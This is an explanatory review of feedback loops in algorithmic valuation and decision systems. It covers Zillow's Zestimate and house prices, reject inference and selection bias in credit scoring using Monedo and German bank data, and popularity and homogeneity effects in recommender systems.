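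Fu and colleagues used the start of the pandemic for a test with real data. They looked at homes that were listed in the month before the United States declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020 but found a buyer only afterwards. The owners had set their listing prices without knowing what was coming, so the ratio of sale price to listing price shows how demand had shifted in each zip code. The researchers compared this ratio with its 2019 level and adjusted for the features of the homes and the area. They treated the remaining difference as a temporary local disturbance, then followed new listings in the zip codes where it was positive or negative.

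| Homes listed in 2020 | Zestimate before listing | Listing price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June | +4.8%* | +4.3%* | +4.7%* |
| July–August | +4.5% | +4.9%* | +2.7% |
| September–October | +2.1% | +2.7% | +1.7% |
| November–December | +4.0% | +2.3% | −2.7% |

The figures show how much higher values were in the zip codes with positive disturbances, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level. The gap in prices shrank, as the simulation predicted, and the test shows no sign of a runaway loop. The evidence is weaker for Zestimates, whose gap at the end of the year was nearly as large as in the summer but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The test also cannot measure how strong the loop is, because a disturbance would fade with any gain below one, including zero.

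### When good accuracy figures make people rely on the algorithm more

Malik and Manzoor's theoretical model leads to a more worrying result. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and its Zestimate is $440,000. If buyers and sellers give the Zestimate half the weight in their own valuations, the house will sell for about $420,000. Zillow can't observe the true value, so it compares the Zestimate with the sale price and records an error of $20,000, half the true one. In general, if people give the Zestimate a weight of α, the recorded error is

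(1 − α) × true error,

plus or minus some random variation in the sale price.

The model then assumes that people choose α by comparing the error that Zillow reports with their own:

α = own error² / (own error² + reported error²).

A smaller reported error makes people rely on the Zestimate more. This reliance pulls sale prices closer to the Zestimate, which reduces the reported error further.

In Malik and Manzoor's example, people misjudge a $1 million home by $10,000 on their own, and the algorithm's reported error is $20,000 before anyone sees its valuations. People first give the algorithm's valuation a weight of 0.2. The reported error then falls to $16,000, and the weight rises to 0.28. This continues until the weight reaches 0.5 and the reported error $10,000, although the true error is still about $18,700.

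This example lies exactly at a tipping point. If the algorithm's reported error had started at $19,000, the weight would have kept rising to 1. Every home would then sell for its Zestimate and the reported error would be zero, but prices would no longer contain any independent information about what homes were worth. So in this model, a more accurate algorithm can do more damage. Prices would be too low as often as too high, so there would be no bubble across the whole market, but one type of house in one neighbourhood could stay overpriced for some time.

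In both Malik and Manzoor's model and the simulation by Fu and colleagues, an error in one home's valuation fades if people's reliance on the Zestimate stays fixed. Fu and colleagues kept people's responses constant, at values estimated from 2019 data. Malik and Manzoor instead assume that reliance grows as the reported error shrinks, that people take the reported error at face value, and that Zillow doesn't correct it. If people knew the true error, they would become more cautious as that error grew, and reliance would stop spiralling upwards.

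The available data fit constant reliance better. Malik and Manzoor cite older studies in which homeowners misjudged their homes' values by between 5% and 16%. If the owner's error is 14% and the Zestimate's is 7%, the formula gives a starting weight of 0.8, far above the 0.15 that Malik and Manzoor measured. They suggest that many people don't see the Zestimate or don't trust it, which would weaken the spiral. The Zestimate's reported error also shows no sign of falling sharply. It was 6.9% for homes off the market in 2022, and *GenZ* reports a 2024 figure of 7.01%. But a national median could hide a spiral in a few small areas.

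Malik and Manzoor offer one piece of anecdotal evidence that Zillow's algorithm had been overconfident. When Zillow updated the algorithm in June 2021, the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%, yet the range displayed around each Zestimate widened from 22.7% to 24.7% of the home's value. They think Zillow may have been correcting a range that was too narrow. Even if it was, feedback may not have been the cause of the narrow range.

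### Could errors in both directions push prices up?

Fu and colleagues expect overestimates and underestimates to cancel out, but Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* that both can raise prices. If Zillow undervalues a house by $20,000, buyers who visit can see what it is worth and pay the full value. The algorithm then attributes the extra $20,000 to a rise in the location's value and raises its valuations of nearby houses. If Zillow overvalues a house by $20,000, the owner holds out for the estimated price and gets it, and the neighbours then ask for more too.

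The argument requires every house to sell for its Zestimate or its true value, whichever is higher. If half the Zestimates were $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low, the average house would sell for $10,000 more than it was worth, even though the Zestimates were right on average. Silaghi and colleagues simulated a city of about a million houses under this rule, and prices rose in proportion to the size of the errors.

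They justify the rule by assuming a permanent seller's market, in which owners can refuse any offer below the Zestimate. That assumption doesn't match the Pittsburgh data from Fu and colleagues, where the average sale price was $235,000 and the average Zestimate after listing was $249,000. The second figure includes some homes that didn't sell, so the comparison is imperfect, but many homes evidently sold for less than their Zestimates. The ratchet might still operate for a while in a very hot market. Silaghi and colleagues also object that the pandemic test used a shock from outside the loop. This objection is fair, because the test shows how a disturbance in demand fades but doesn't show whether valuation errors build on each other.

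*Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* (2026) gives another reason why errors might accumulate upwards. If several buyers bid for a house and each misjudges its value a little, the highest bid will tend to be too high even if the average bid is right. An algorithm trained on sale prices learns from these winning bids. If the next buyers start from its valuations and the highest bid wins again, prices rise further. In the paper's simulations, prices ended at least 50% above true value in every setting, and in one they reached 235 times true value. But the simulated buyers never learn from past sales or run out of money, so the results show only the direction of this effect, not its likely size.

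### Gains for buyers and sellers in Pittsburgh

A feedback loop can distort some prices while the valuations still help people overall. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (2025), by Fu, Huang and three co-authors, estimates the Zestimate's overall effect using data on more than 4,000 homes listed in Pittsburgh in 2019. Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market* reports that the Zestimate raised sellers' profits by 4.2% and buyers' surplus (the difference between what a home is worth to them and what they pay) by 5.4%. Sellers who were surer of their home's value could wait for a buyer who particularly wanted the home.

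Poor neighbourhoods gained most, with sellers' profits up by nearly 5% and buyers' surplus up by 8.3%. Zestimates tend to be less accurate there, but people in those areas were less certain about house values to begin with, so even a rough valuation helped them more.

These gains come from a model that assumes the Zestimate is correct on average and leaves out bidding wars, so it can't show whether feedback was making Zestimates worse. The result is also compatible with Malik and Manzoor's theory, in which relying on the algorithm reduces costly disagreement over prices but makes each seller's final price riskier. In that theory, sellers who don't mind the risk gain on average, while cautious ones can lose.

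### Did a feedback loop sink Zillow's home-buying business?

Zillow also used to buy and resell houses. In November 2021 it announced that it was closing this business, Zillow Offers, after substantial losses. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes feedback between Zillow's valuations, the company and the market. The closure does not show that this feedback went wrong, because ordinary forecasting mistakes could have caused the same losses.

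Suppose Zillow pays $400,000 for a house and expects to resell it for $420,000 six months later, because local prices have been rising by 10% a year. If prices stop rising, Zillow won't make the extra $20,000, whether or not its valuations influenced the market. *Fairness Drift* (2026) found this kind of error in property-tax valuations in the Chicago area. When price trends reversed, houses were most overvalued in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. In two of the reassessments, each extra 10% or so of annual growth in the training data went with an overvaluation of about 3.4%.

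A home-buying company can also lose money when its valuations are right on average. Suppose it bids on 100 houses worth $400,000 each, offering $420,000 for half and $380,000 for the other half. If only the owners with high offers accept, it overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. The company can correct this selection effect because each disappointing resale shows that it paid too much.

A loop could have caused the losses only if Zillow's valuations raised sale prices and those prices then raised its later valuations. Zillow's own purchases could have contributed, since the prices it paid would appear in the sales records. But according to figures that Malik and Manzoor cite, all companies of this kind together made only about 1% of American home purchases in 2019, so any such effect was probably local. Errors also had little time to build up. Homes in Boston and Pittsburgh took more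 than ten weeks on average to go from listing to completed sale, so a company that resold within a few months would see only one or two full cycles of the loop through sale prices.

Malik and Manzoor argue that a home-buying platform should profit from an uncorrected loop, because it prices homes well and its random gains and losses average out over hundreds of houses. Zillow's losses offer little support for this argument, though they don't refute it. *Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* notes that the public record fits its theory of inflated winning bids, but fits a change in the housing market, operational mistakes or limits on capital equally well. To show that a loop caused the losses, researchers would need to compare areas where Zillow bought heavily with similar areas where it didn't, and find that its valuations had pushed up sale prices and then risen further because of them.

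## How large is the distortion in lending data, and can it be corrected without new loans?

Lenders see outcomes only for the loans they grant, which distorts both the training and the testing of their next model. In the best data available, from the online lender Monedo, the distortion in testing appears to be the larger problem. Reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid, improved the model a little. The best method cut the default rate among the applicants a model would accept from 23.9% to 22.1%, while the crudest raised it to 31.4%. These results come from a single round of training, and the evidence on repeated retraining in lending comes from simulations.

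### What Monedo's random loans revealed

Monedo, a German company, made small loans to people in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Kozodoi and colleagues, three of whom worked there, analysed 39,579 applications the company accepted and 18,047 it refused. They had 2,409 features for each applicant, from income to the number of clicks on the application form. They counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row.

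Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications without scoring them, including many it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the ordinary accepted ones. The sampling error on the 66% is about 2 points either way, too small to explain the gap. Monedo was trying to pick safer borrowers, so the gap isn't in itself an error.

The two figures also give a rough estimate of how many refused applicants would have defaulted. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's usual acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. If it accepted 30% of applicants and 39% of those defaulted, about 78% of the rest would have to default to bring the overall rate to 66%. Across the range of acceptance rates, that share varies from 73% to 84%. Most refusals were therefore right, but roughly a sixth to a quarter of the refused applicants would have repaid.

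The data set contains more than twice as many accepted applications as refused ones, which doesn't fit an acceptance rate of 20% to 40%. It probably leaves out many refusals. If it were complete, more than 100% of the refused applicants would have had to default to produce an overall default rate of 66%. Such an omission matters for any method that uses the refused applications to infer what the whole population looks like.

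### Damage to the model and damage to its test

A simulation can separate the two kinds of damage because the researchers know whether each simulated applicant would have repaid. In the 500-round simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, 100 people apply in each round, 70 of whom would default, and the lender accepts the 15 who look safest. The researchers judge the model by the default rate among the applicants it rates safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

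When the lender tested its model on accepted applicants, it expected a default rate of about 1.4%, but the true rate was about 21%. Much of that was unavoidable, because only 30% of applicants were good and a lender accepting 40% has to take some bad ones. Even a perfect model would average about 7%, and a model trained on every applicant's outcome had a default rate of about 15%. The lack of outcomes for rejected applicants therefore raised the default rate by about 6 points and made the lender's forecast almost 20 points too low.

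The forecast was so inaccurate because the test included only the safest 20% to 40% of people who were already among the safest 15%, or roughly the safest 3% to 6% of all applicants.

With Monedo's real loans, the forecast of the default rate was typically wrong by 3.6 percentage points, so the simulation is an extreme case. The damage to Monedo's model is harder to measure, because nobody has outcomes for all its applicants. But a simple model trained on only 1,967 random loans did better on all four of the researchers' measures than one trained on accepted loans.

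Testing a model only on accepted loans can make it look worse at ranking applicants while making the loans it would approve look safer. A common measure of ranking is AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019), an earlier analysis of the same applications, reported an AUC of 0.730 on accepted loans and 0.801 on the random ones. The score was probably lower on accepted loans because accepted applicants are more alike and so harder to tell apart. Among the 30% of people the model rated safest, 84.4% repaid in the accepted group and 79.4% in the random one.

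At Monedo, the AUC on accepted loans was misleading and also did not help identify the best model. When the researchers compared models with different settings, the ranking by AUC on accepted loans had a correlation of about 0.01 with the ranking on random loans.

### How reject inference works

The simplest method labels every refused applicant as a defaulter. A slightly less crude method counts refused applicants with top credit bureau ratings as repayers and those with the lowest rating as defaulters. The other main methods use the lender's own data.

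**Reweighting** gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. Suppose 100 applicants have steady jobs and 100 have casual work. The lender accepts 80 of the first group, of whom 8 default, and 20 of the second, of whom 6 default. The raw default rate is 14%. If each accepted steady worker counts as 1.25 people and each accepted casual worker as 5, the weighted rate is 20%. This is correct for all 200 applicants if outcomes are missing at random, meaning that within each group the refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as the accepted ones. The method can't help with a group that received no loans. It also makes the estimate depend heavily on a few borrowers, since one more default among the 20 casual workers would raise it by 2.5 percentage points.

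**Parceling** assigns made-up outcomes to refused applicants. The lender scores them with a model trained on accepted loans and sorts them into bands by predicted risk. If 25% of accepted applicants in a band defaulted, the analyst labels a random 25% of the refused applicants in that band as defaulters. An analyst who thinks the refused applicants were riskier than their features suggest can multiply the rate, say by 1.5, but the records don't show what the multiplier should be. Kozodoi and colleagues tried 1, 2 and 3 on the Monedo data and chose 1, which treats refused applicants as no riskier than accepted ones with the same score.

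A related method, hard cutoff augmentation, labels refused applicants as defaulters if their predicted risk is above a chosen cutoff and as repayers if it is below. With a 50% cutoff, every refused applicant with a 60% predicted risk is labeled a defaulter, and the new model is trained on the old model's prediction as if it were a known outcome.

Heckman's selection model, from 1979, is designed for outcomes that are missing not at random. Analysts can use it to try to infer what loan officers knew that the data leave out. In the two-step version, the analyst first estimates each applicant's chance of acceptance. Someone who got a loan despite a 10% chance probably had something unrecorded in their favour, while someone with a 90% chance needed no such help. If the unrecorded factor follows a bell curve, its expected value is the height of the curve at the acceptance cutoff divided by the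 chance of acceptance. That gives 1.75 standard deviations for the first person and 0.19 for the second. The analyst then adds this number as a feature when predicting default. If it predicts repayment, the officers' unrecorded knowledge was useful, and the model can allow for refused applicants having less in their favour.

This works badly when the acceptance decision and the risk of default depend on almost the same things, as they do when the old model is accurate. The extra feature then gives the new model little new information.

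**Self-learning** labels a few refused applicants at a time, starting with those the model is surest about. The version that Kozodoi and colleagues designed for lending has five steps:

1. Discard the refused applicants who look least like anyone the lender accepted.
2. Take a random 30% of the rest and score them with a logistic regression trained on the accepted loans.
3. Label the safest 1% as repayers and the riskiest 2% as defaulters, and ignore everyone in between.
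4. Add them to the training data and fit a more powerful model, made of many decision trees.
5. Repeat up to five times, stopping when the model no longer improves.

The logistic regression assigns the labels because it can extrapolate and is less prone to extreme predictions. With Monedo's data, the first round would label only about 160 of the 18,047 refused applicants. The researchers designed the method to leave most of the bias in the data because they found that wrong labels do more harm than missing ones.

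### How the methods scored

The table shows how well each method's model did on Monedo's random loans. The default rate again covers the applicants the model rated safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Method | AUC | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Label all refused as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman, both equations fitted together | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Credit bureau ratings | 0.798 | 25.1% |
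| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Heckman, two steps | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling all refused applicants as bad did worst because it trains the new model to predict the old model's refusals. If my estimate above is right, between 16% and 27% of those labels were wrong, and they were attached to the people the lender most needed to reconsider. Recording good applicants as defaulters is worse than leaving them out of the data, because it adds false evidence that the lender was right to refuse them.

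In the 2019 analysis, this method raised AUC on accepted loans slightly, from 0.730 to 0.733, but lowered it on random loans from 0.801 to 0.680. A lender without random loans would have seen only the improvement and might have chosen the method.

Most of the other methods made little difference. The better Heckman result came from using a stronger model in the second step, which violates one of the method's statistical assumptions. It is also unclear what the reweighting result shows, because the appendix describes the best weights as the number of accepted applicants in a group divided by the number in the comparison sample, the reverse of the formula in the main text. Unless that description is a mistake, the result provides little evidence about ordinary reweighting.

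Self-learning's advantage is useful but is based on few loans. Accepting 30% of the random sample means about 590 loans, so lowering the default rate by 1.8 percentage points means about ten fewer defaults. The researchers report that most of the method's advantages are statistically significant, but their 100 trials reuse the same 1,967 people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They also designed the method. Without their additions, self-learning had a default rate of 23.9%, no better than ignoring refused applicants.

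The benefit of self-learning should also vary between lenders. In the simulations, it helped when the lender accepted fewer than about 20% of applicants, and Heckman's method outperformed it only when staff overrode more than about 20% of the model's decisions. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which favours methods that assume outcomes are missing at random. A bank whose staff often overrule its model might get quite different results.

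An earlier study, *Sample Selection Bias in Credit Scoring Models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003), used data that included outcomes for applicants whom a lender would normally have refused. It also found only a minimal difference in accuracy, at the lender's actual cutoff, between a model trained on accepted applicants and one trained on all applicants. But testing on accepted applicants alone could greatly overstate a model's accuracy. These results, from an older data set with far fewer features, also suggest that leaving out refused applicants distorts accuracy estimates more than it harms the model.

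Researchers still disagree about whether reject inference is worth doing. *Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some attribute any benefit to chance, while others consider it good practice with moderate gains. The Monedo results support a middle view, that a carefully limited correction probably helps a little but a careless one can be much worse than making no correction.

### Testing a model without random loans

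Since the distortion affects the test more than the model, a lender may gain more by correcting the test. Kozodoi and colleagues propose adding refused applicants to the test with guessed outcomes. Suppose a new model would accept ten people from a test set. Six of them had loans, and one of those defaulted. The other four were refused, and the old model gave each a 50% risk of default. The lender draws random outcomes for these four many times and averages the results, which gives about three defaults in ten, compared with one in six if it tested only on the people who had loans.

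On Monedo's data, this method cut the typical error in the forecast default rate from 3.6 points to 1.3, and the error in AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. In the simulation, it cut the typical error from 20 points to about 9. The method relies on the old model's risk estimates for people who were refused loans, so it can't detect errors in those estimates. For example, if the old model overestimates the risk of self-employed drivers, the test will give a new model a lower score for accepting them.

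The researchers estimate that better testing would earn a lender $29.27 more on an average loan of $375, compared with $2.97 for self-learning. The larger figure is doubtful, because they also say that better testing gains at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which would be about $21 on that loan. The gain comes mainly from choosing a better acceptance rate. The loan sizes and interest rates are assumptions based on American data.

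The 2019 paper suggests another test, called kickout, based on which borrowers a corrected model stops accepting. Suppose the original model accepts 100 people with known outcomes, 20 of them bad. After reject inference, the new model drops 10 of the bad borrowers and 8 of the good ones to make room for people the lender had refused. Its score is the share of bad borrowers dropped minus the share of good ones dropped, or 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A score of 1 would mean that it dropped all the bad borrowers and none of the good ones.

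Kickout doesn't require outcomes for the newcomers, because it assumes that they are riskier on average than the people already accepted. Its ranking of 28 versions of self-learning had a correlation of 0.41 with their ranking on random loans. That makes it a weak guide, though better than AUC on accepted loans, which had a correlation of roughly zero. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, which proposes another way of labelling refused applicants, uses a measure based on kickout and reports a trade-off between that measure and ordinary accuracy. A lender with no random loans would have difficulty deciding which measure to trust.

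### Why the records can't show how large the correction should be

If staff used unrecorded information, a lender needs to know how much it affected their decisions. To estimate this, statisticians look for a shadow variable, a recorded feature that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on who got a loan.

Suppose 100 applicants look identical except that 50 have had the same phone number for years and 50 have not. In the first group 45 would repay, and in the second 35 would. The lender ignores how long applicants have had their numbers. If it also had no hidden information about repayment, it would accept as many people from one group as from the other. But if its staff can partly tell who will repay, and accept 75% of the good applicants and 25% of the bad ones, they will accept 35 people from the first group and 30 from the second. The imbalance shows that hidden information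 affected the decisions, and its size helps to estimate how much.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* re-examines a 2013 attempt to do this with the German bank's 9,780 applications. The original analysis used the number of months that applicants had lived at their current address because, of the bank's 13 features, it had the least effect on acceptance. But it also barely predicted repayment. Its test statistic for predicting default was 0.33, and the usual minimum is 10.

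The resulting estimate was that, among applicants with identical recorded features, the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good borrower than for a bad one. According to the reanalysis, any figure between about 1.6 and 630,000 fits the data almost equally well, and even this range may be too narrow. The low end would mean that the bank's staff had slightly useful private information, and the high end that they could tell almost perfectly who would repay. The bank would need very different corrections in the two cases.

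None of the bank's other features would have worked as a shadow variable either. Only the credit bureau score predicted default strongly enough, and it was also among the features that most influenced acceptance. Bücker, who took part in both analyses, proves that this overlap follows from how banks build scoring models. They build them to predict default, so the models use any feature that helps, and that feature then affects who gets a loan. The exception is a feature that predicts default in a way the model can't represent. For instance, if both very young and very old applicants default more often, a model that allows only a straight-line effect of age will miss the pattern, which could then serve as a shadow variable. But an analyst who has outcomes only for accepted applicants may not know that the pattern exists.

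A more basic problem with the German data is that they include few loans to new customers, which would matter even if outcomes were missing at random. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so about 250 loans have to represent 3,872 new applicants. Reweighting would count one borrower as 307 people. The weighted data contain about as much information as 342 equally weighted applications.

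A lender can still test how much its conclusions depend on the assumption that applicants with the same recorded features were equally likely to be accepted whether they would repay or default. In one bank's accepted loans to existing customers, nine estimated effects on default were statistically significant. If applicants who would repay were up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as those with the same recorded features who would default, the bank could be confident of the direction of only one of the nine, the effect of having the worst credit bureau rating. So the data can support a few strong conclusions, but not a full corrected model.

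### Noisier scores for minority borrowers

A lender can also know less about some groups because their credit files contain less information. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), a study of American mortgage lending, Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their files are thinner and much less because of the formula used to calculate the scores. They estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would remove about half of the gap in approval rates.

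Noise can lead to refusals even if a score is right on average. Suppose half of a group would repay 95% of the time and the other half 65%, for an average of 80%, and the lender's cutoff is 85%. A precise score separates the two halves, and the lender accepts the first. An uninformative score gives everybody 80%, so the lender accepts nobody. If the cutoff were 75%, a lender using the uninformative score would accept everybody. Noise therefore hurts a group most when the cutoff is above the group's average.

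Earlier refusals could have kept these files thin, but the study doesn't show that they did. People may also have short credit histories because they are young, recently moved to the country or prefer not to borrow. To show a loop, researchers would need to follow otherwise similar people who were granted or refused credit for reasons unrelated to their risk, and check whether the refused group later had less precise scores.

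Models can also misjudge a group's average risk, sometimes in a minority's favor. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 loans that an American online platform made in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The researchers traced the differences to a model that underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. The platform withheld its risk scores, so they tested their own model, built from the same features. They also inferred race and gender from names and other information.

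The audit measured the error at one point in time, so it can't show where the error came from or whether it was growing. The error may not involve a feedback loop. American law kept race and gender out of the model, and if the other features can't fully stand in for them, more data of the same kind won't remove the error. Retraining would then reproduce it each time, like the constant push in the loop-gain formula. A loop could still enlarge the error if, for example, overpriced loans caused more women to default.

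### What happens over repeated retraining

In the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, the model trained on accepted applicants improved gradually over 500 rounds as its data grew, but it remained worse than the model trained on every applicant's outcome. The lender always accepted the 15% of applicants who looked safest, so it never stopped lending, and neither the population nor anyone's behaviour changed. A lender with a fixed cutoff, or one whose interest rates affect whether borrowers default, could do worse.

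Scarone and Baeza-Yates simulated retraining with real loan records from Taiwan, China and the United States. Their simulated bank trains a model on a random sample of borrowers. In each later round, it draws new applicants from the remaining records, keeps only those the model accepts, and retrains. A comparison model is trained on all applicants. The bank's accuracy fell slightly, but precision held steady or rose a little, and recall, the share of positive cases that a model identifies, rose substantially. A manager watching these numbers could easily think the model was improving.

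Recall rises partly because the bank's new records leave out applicants it refused who would have repaid. Suppose the bank's first records contain 1,000 people who would repay, and its model identifies 800 of them, so recall is 80%. The bank then adds 1,000 people whom it accepted and who repaid. By definition, the model identified all of them, so recall rises to 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%, even if the model is no better.

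These results need some caution. The paper defines a positive case as someone who repays, but the scores it reports for its initial models make sense only if a positive case is someone who defaults, so it's unclear whether recall rose for repayers or for defaulters. Accuracy on the American data was about 97%, which is suspiciously high for loan prediction and may mean that the features included facts recorded after the loans were made. All three data sets consist of people who had already obtained credit, so even the comparison model had no data on applicants whom real lenders had refused.

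Their 2026 follow-up, *The Illusion of Improvement*, adds reject inference to the retraining cycle. Accuracy improved, but recall, here the share of defaulters screened out, collapsed. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants would repay and 20 would default. One model flags 22 people, 10 of whom would default, and gets 78 of the 100 right. Another flags only two people, both future defaulters, and gets 82 right. The second model is more accurate but catches 10% of the defaulters instead of 50%. In this case the loop leads the lender to accept too many people, whereas discussions of this topic usually begin with borrowers who were wrongly refused.

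None of the studies in this section observes a working lender's model over several retrainings.

| Study | Applicants | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Kozodoi and colleagues, Monedo data | Real, including random approvals | A single round for each method |
| Kozodoi and colleagues, simulation | Invented | 500 simulated rounds |
| Scarone and Baeza-Yates | Real past borrowers | Simulated rounds |
| *The price of a weak shadow variable* | Real | None |
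| Blattner and Nelson | Real | None |
| Coots and colleagues | Real | None |

A lender could fill this gap if it kept every version of its model and approved a few applicants at random in each period. It could then run each version on the same random loans and see whether errors about the people it usually refuses were shrinking, persisting or growing. Monedo's sample was large enough for one such comparison, but the published work uses it only to compare correction methods.

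## What have recommender systems shown about these loops?

Recommender systems choose which videos, films or products a website shows to each user. They get responses quickly and retrain often, so researchers can follow a working system through many cycles of its feedback loop. No study in the previous section did this for a lender. A live experiment on a large video platform found that more exploratory training data led to better recommendations, and the benefit was still growing after three months. Simulations suggest that loops can make popular items more popular and users more alike, but several of them rely on assumptions that make this result likely.

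### How clicks become misleading records

A video platform learns whether someone likes a video only if it shows them that video, just as a lender learns whether someone repays a loan only if it approves the loan. The platform misses almost all of these outcomes, though, because each day it picks only a few hundred videos for each user from billions.

The clicks a recommender records depend partly on where each item appeared. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulate users who multiply each item's appeal by n to the power −0.8, where n is its position in the list, and choose the item with the highest result. The multiplier is 1 for the top item, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth. A user therefore chooses the tenth item over the first only if it appeals to them more than six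 times as much. A model that treats clicks as evidence of taste alone will overrate the items the previous model put at the top.

Popularity enters the data in a similar way. Suppose a platform has 900 viewing records, and the average film in them has 100 viewers. It recommends films that average 120 viewers, and users add 100 records by watching them. The average in the data rises to 102. If users add another 100 records from recommendations that are again 20 above the average, it rises to 103.8. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) derive the general form of this pattern in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*. They assume that the system always recommends films more popular than the average in its data. Each increase gets smaller as the data grow, so the formula doesn't imply a runaway loop.

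Old recommendations also distort tests of new systems. Chaney and colleagues point out that a test on a platform's past clicks favours systems similar to the one that was running when the clicks were collected. They give the example of MovieLens, a film-recommendation website whose public data sets many researchers use. The site recommends films by collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from those of similar users, so other collaborative filters will probably score well on its data. A lender has much the same problem if it tests a new model only on loans its old model approved.

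### Simulated users who become more alike

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users. In each round, every user chose one item and ten new items arrived. They compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on each user's true preferences. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If two people have each watched ten videos, with five in common, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.

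When the researchers waited 50 rounds and then trained each recommender once, similar users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference later faded. When they retrained each recommender every round from the tenth to the hundredth, the difference kept growing, but users' benefit from their choices did not grow to match. Users who did worst tended to have become most like their nearest neighbour.

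This result depends on two features of the simulation's design. The simulated users already knew, on average, 98% of what an item was worth to them, so recommendations could teach them little, but an item's position could still mislead them. Retraining fed old recommendations back into the model, but it also let the model recommend items that had arrived since the last training. The model trained once could recommend only old items, so some of the difference between the two may come from which items each could recommend.

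*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) uses a similar comparison to calculate the share of an effect that comes from retraining. If 60% of a city's venues get no visits when the model is retrained and 45% get none when it isn't, the loop's share is (60 − 45)/60, or a quarter. The same caution applies here because a model that never retrains also goes out of date.

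Mansoury and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of recommendations with three algorithms, starting from about a million real MovieLens ratings by 4,331 men and 1,709 women. The recommended films became more popular on average, and the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user fell. Women's recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than men's did, and towards the genre mix of the original ratings, three-quarters of which came from men.

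The researchers stress that these changes are in the records, not in what people like. The simulated users accepted films based on each film's rank in the list, so someone who disliked action films would still "watch" one if the system ranked it highly. Profile size may also explain part of the gap between men and women. The women began with an average of 144 ratings and the men with 174, so adding the same number of films changes the average woman's profile more.

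*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that with a recommender feedback loop, individual shoppers bought a wider range of products while total demand became more concentrated. To see how both can happen, suppose 100 shoppers each buy two obscure products that nobody else buys, and a recommender then persuades all of them to add the same three bestsellers. Each shopper now buys five products instead of two, but three products account for 60% of all purchases. In the simulations, whether users became more alike depended on the type of recommender.

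### When an accurate model makes the loop stronger

In the lending examples, good borrowers stayed locked out because the model was wrong about them. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) describe a loop that can occur even when the model is accurate. They assume a performative effect in which a user's interest in an item rises slightly after each click and falls slightly each time the user ignores it.

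Suppose a person with an interest of 0 in an item has a 50% chance of clicking on it, and a person with an interest of 1 has a 73% chance. Each click raises the interest by 0.01, and each showing without a click lowers it by 0.01. Interest that starts at 1 then rises by about 0.0046 per showing on average, and interest that starts at −1 falls at the same rate. Close to zero, each showing strengthens an existing like or dislike by about 0.5% on average, which is a loop gain of 1.005. Small differences therefore grow for as long as the system keeps showing the item.

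Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. Every method except random selection soon settled on about five items. A greedy system that knew the user's interests exactly pushed those interests to extremes faster than two systems that had to learn by exploring. Adding a little noise to the exact system sped up the drift, because by chance it found items whose appeal grew faster. Adding a lot of noise slowed the drift. Continually adding new items also slowed it, since the system could avoid showing any one item too often.

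The simulation shows what happens if clicks strengthen interest, but people can also get bored, which the researchers' equations allow for. For example, if each new interest level is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2, interest settles at 1 from any starting point. The researchers also describe the real-world evidence as conflicting, and cite a 2015 study of Facebook in which people's own choices did more than the algorithm to limit the political views they saw.

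### Keeping the training data apart

Live experiments don't require assumptions about how users behave, but an ordinary A/B test can't measure what a system learns from exploration. The platform gives some users a new system and compares them with the rest, but both systems usually train on everyone's records. If 5% of users get exploratory recommendations, their responses make up about 5% of the training data for both systems. That is too little to change either model much, and any benefit reaches both groups.

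Su, Wang and colleagues at Google solved this in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) by splitting the data on an unnamed short-video platform with billions of users. One group of users got the usual greedy recommendations and another got more exploratory ones. The researchers trained one model only on the first group's records and another only on the second group's. They then used both models to make recommendations through the same greedy system, so any difference in the results had to come from the training data.

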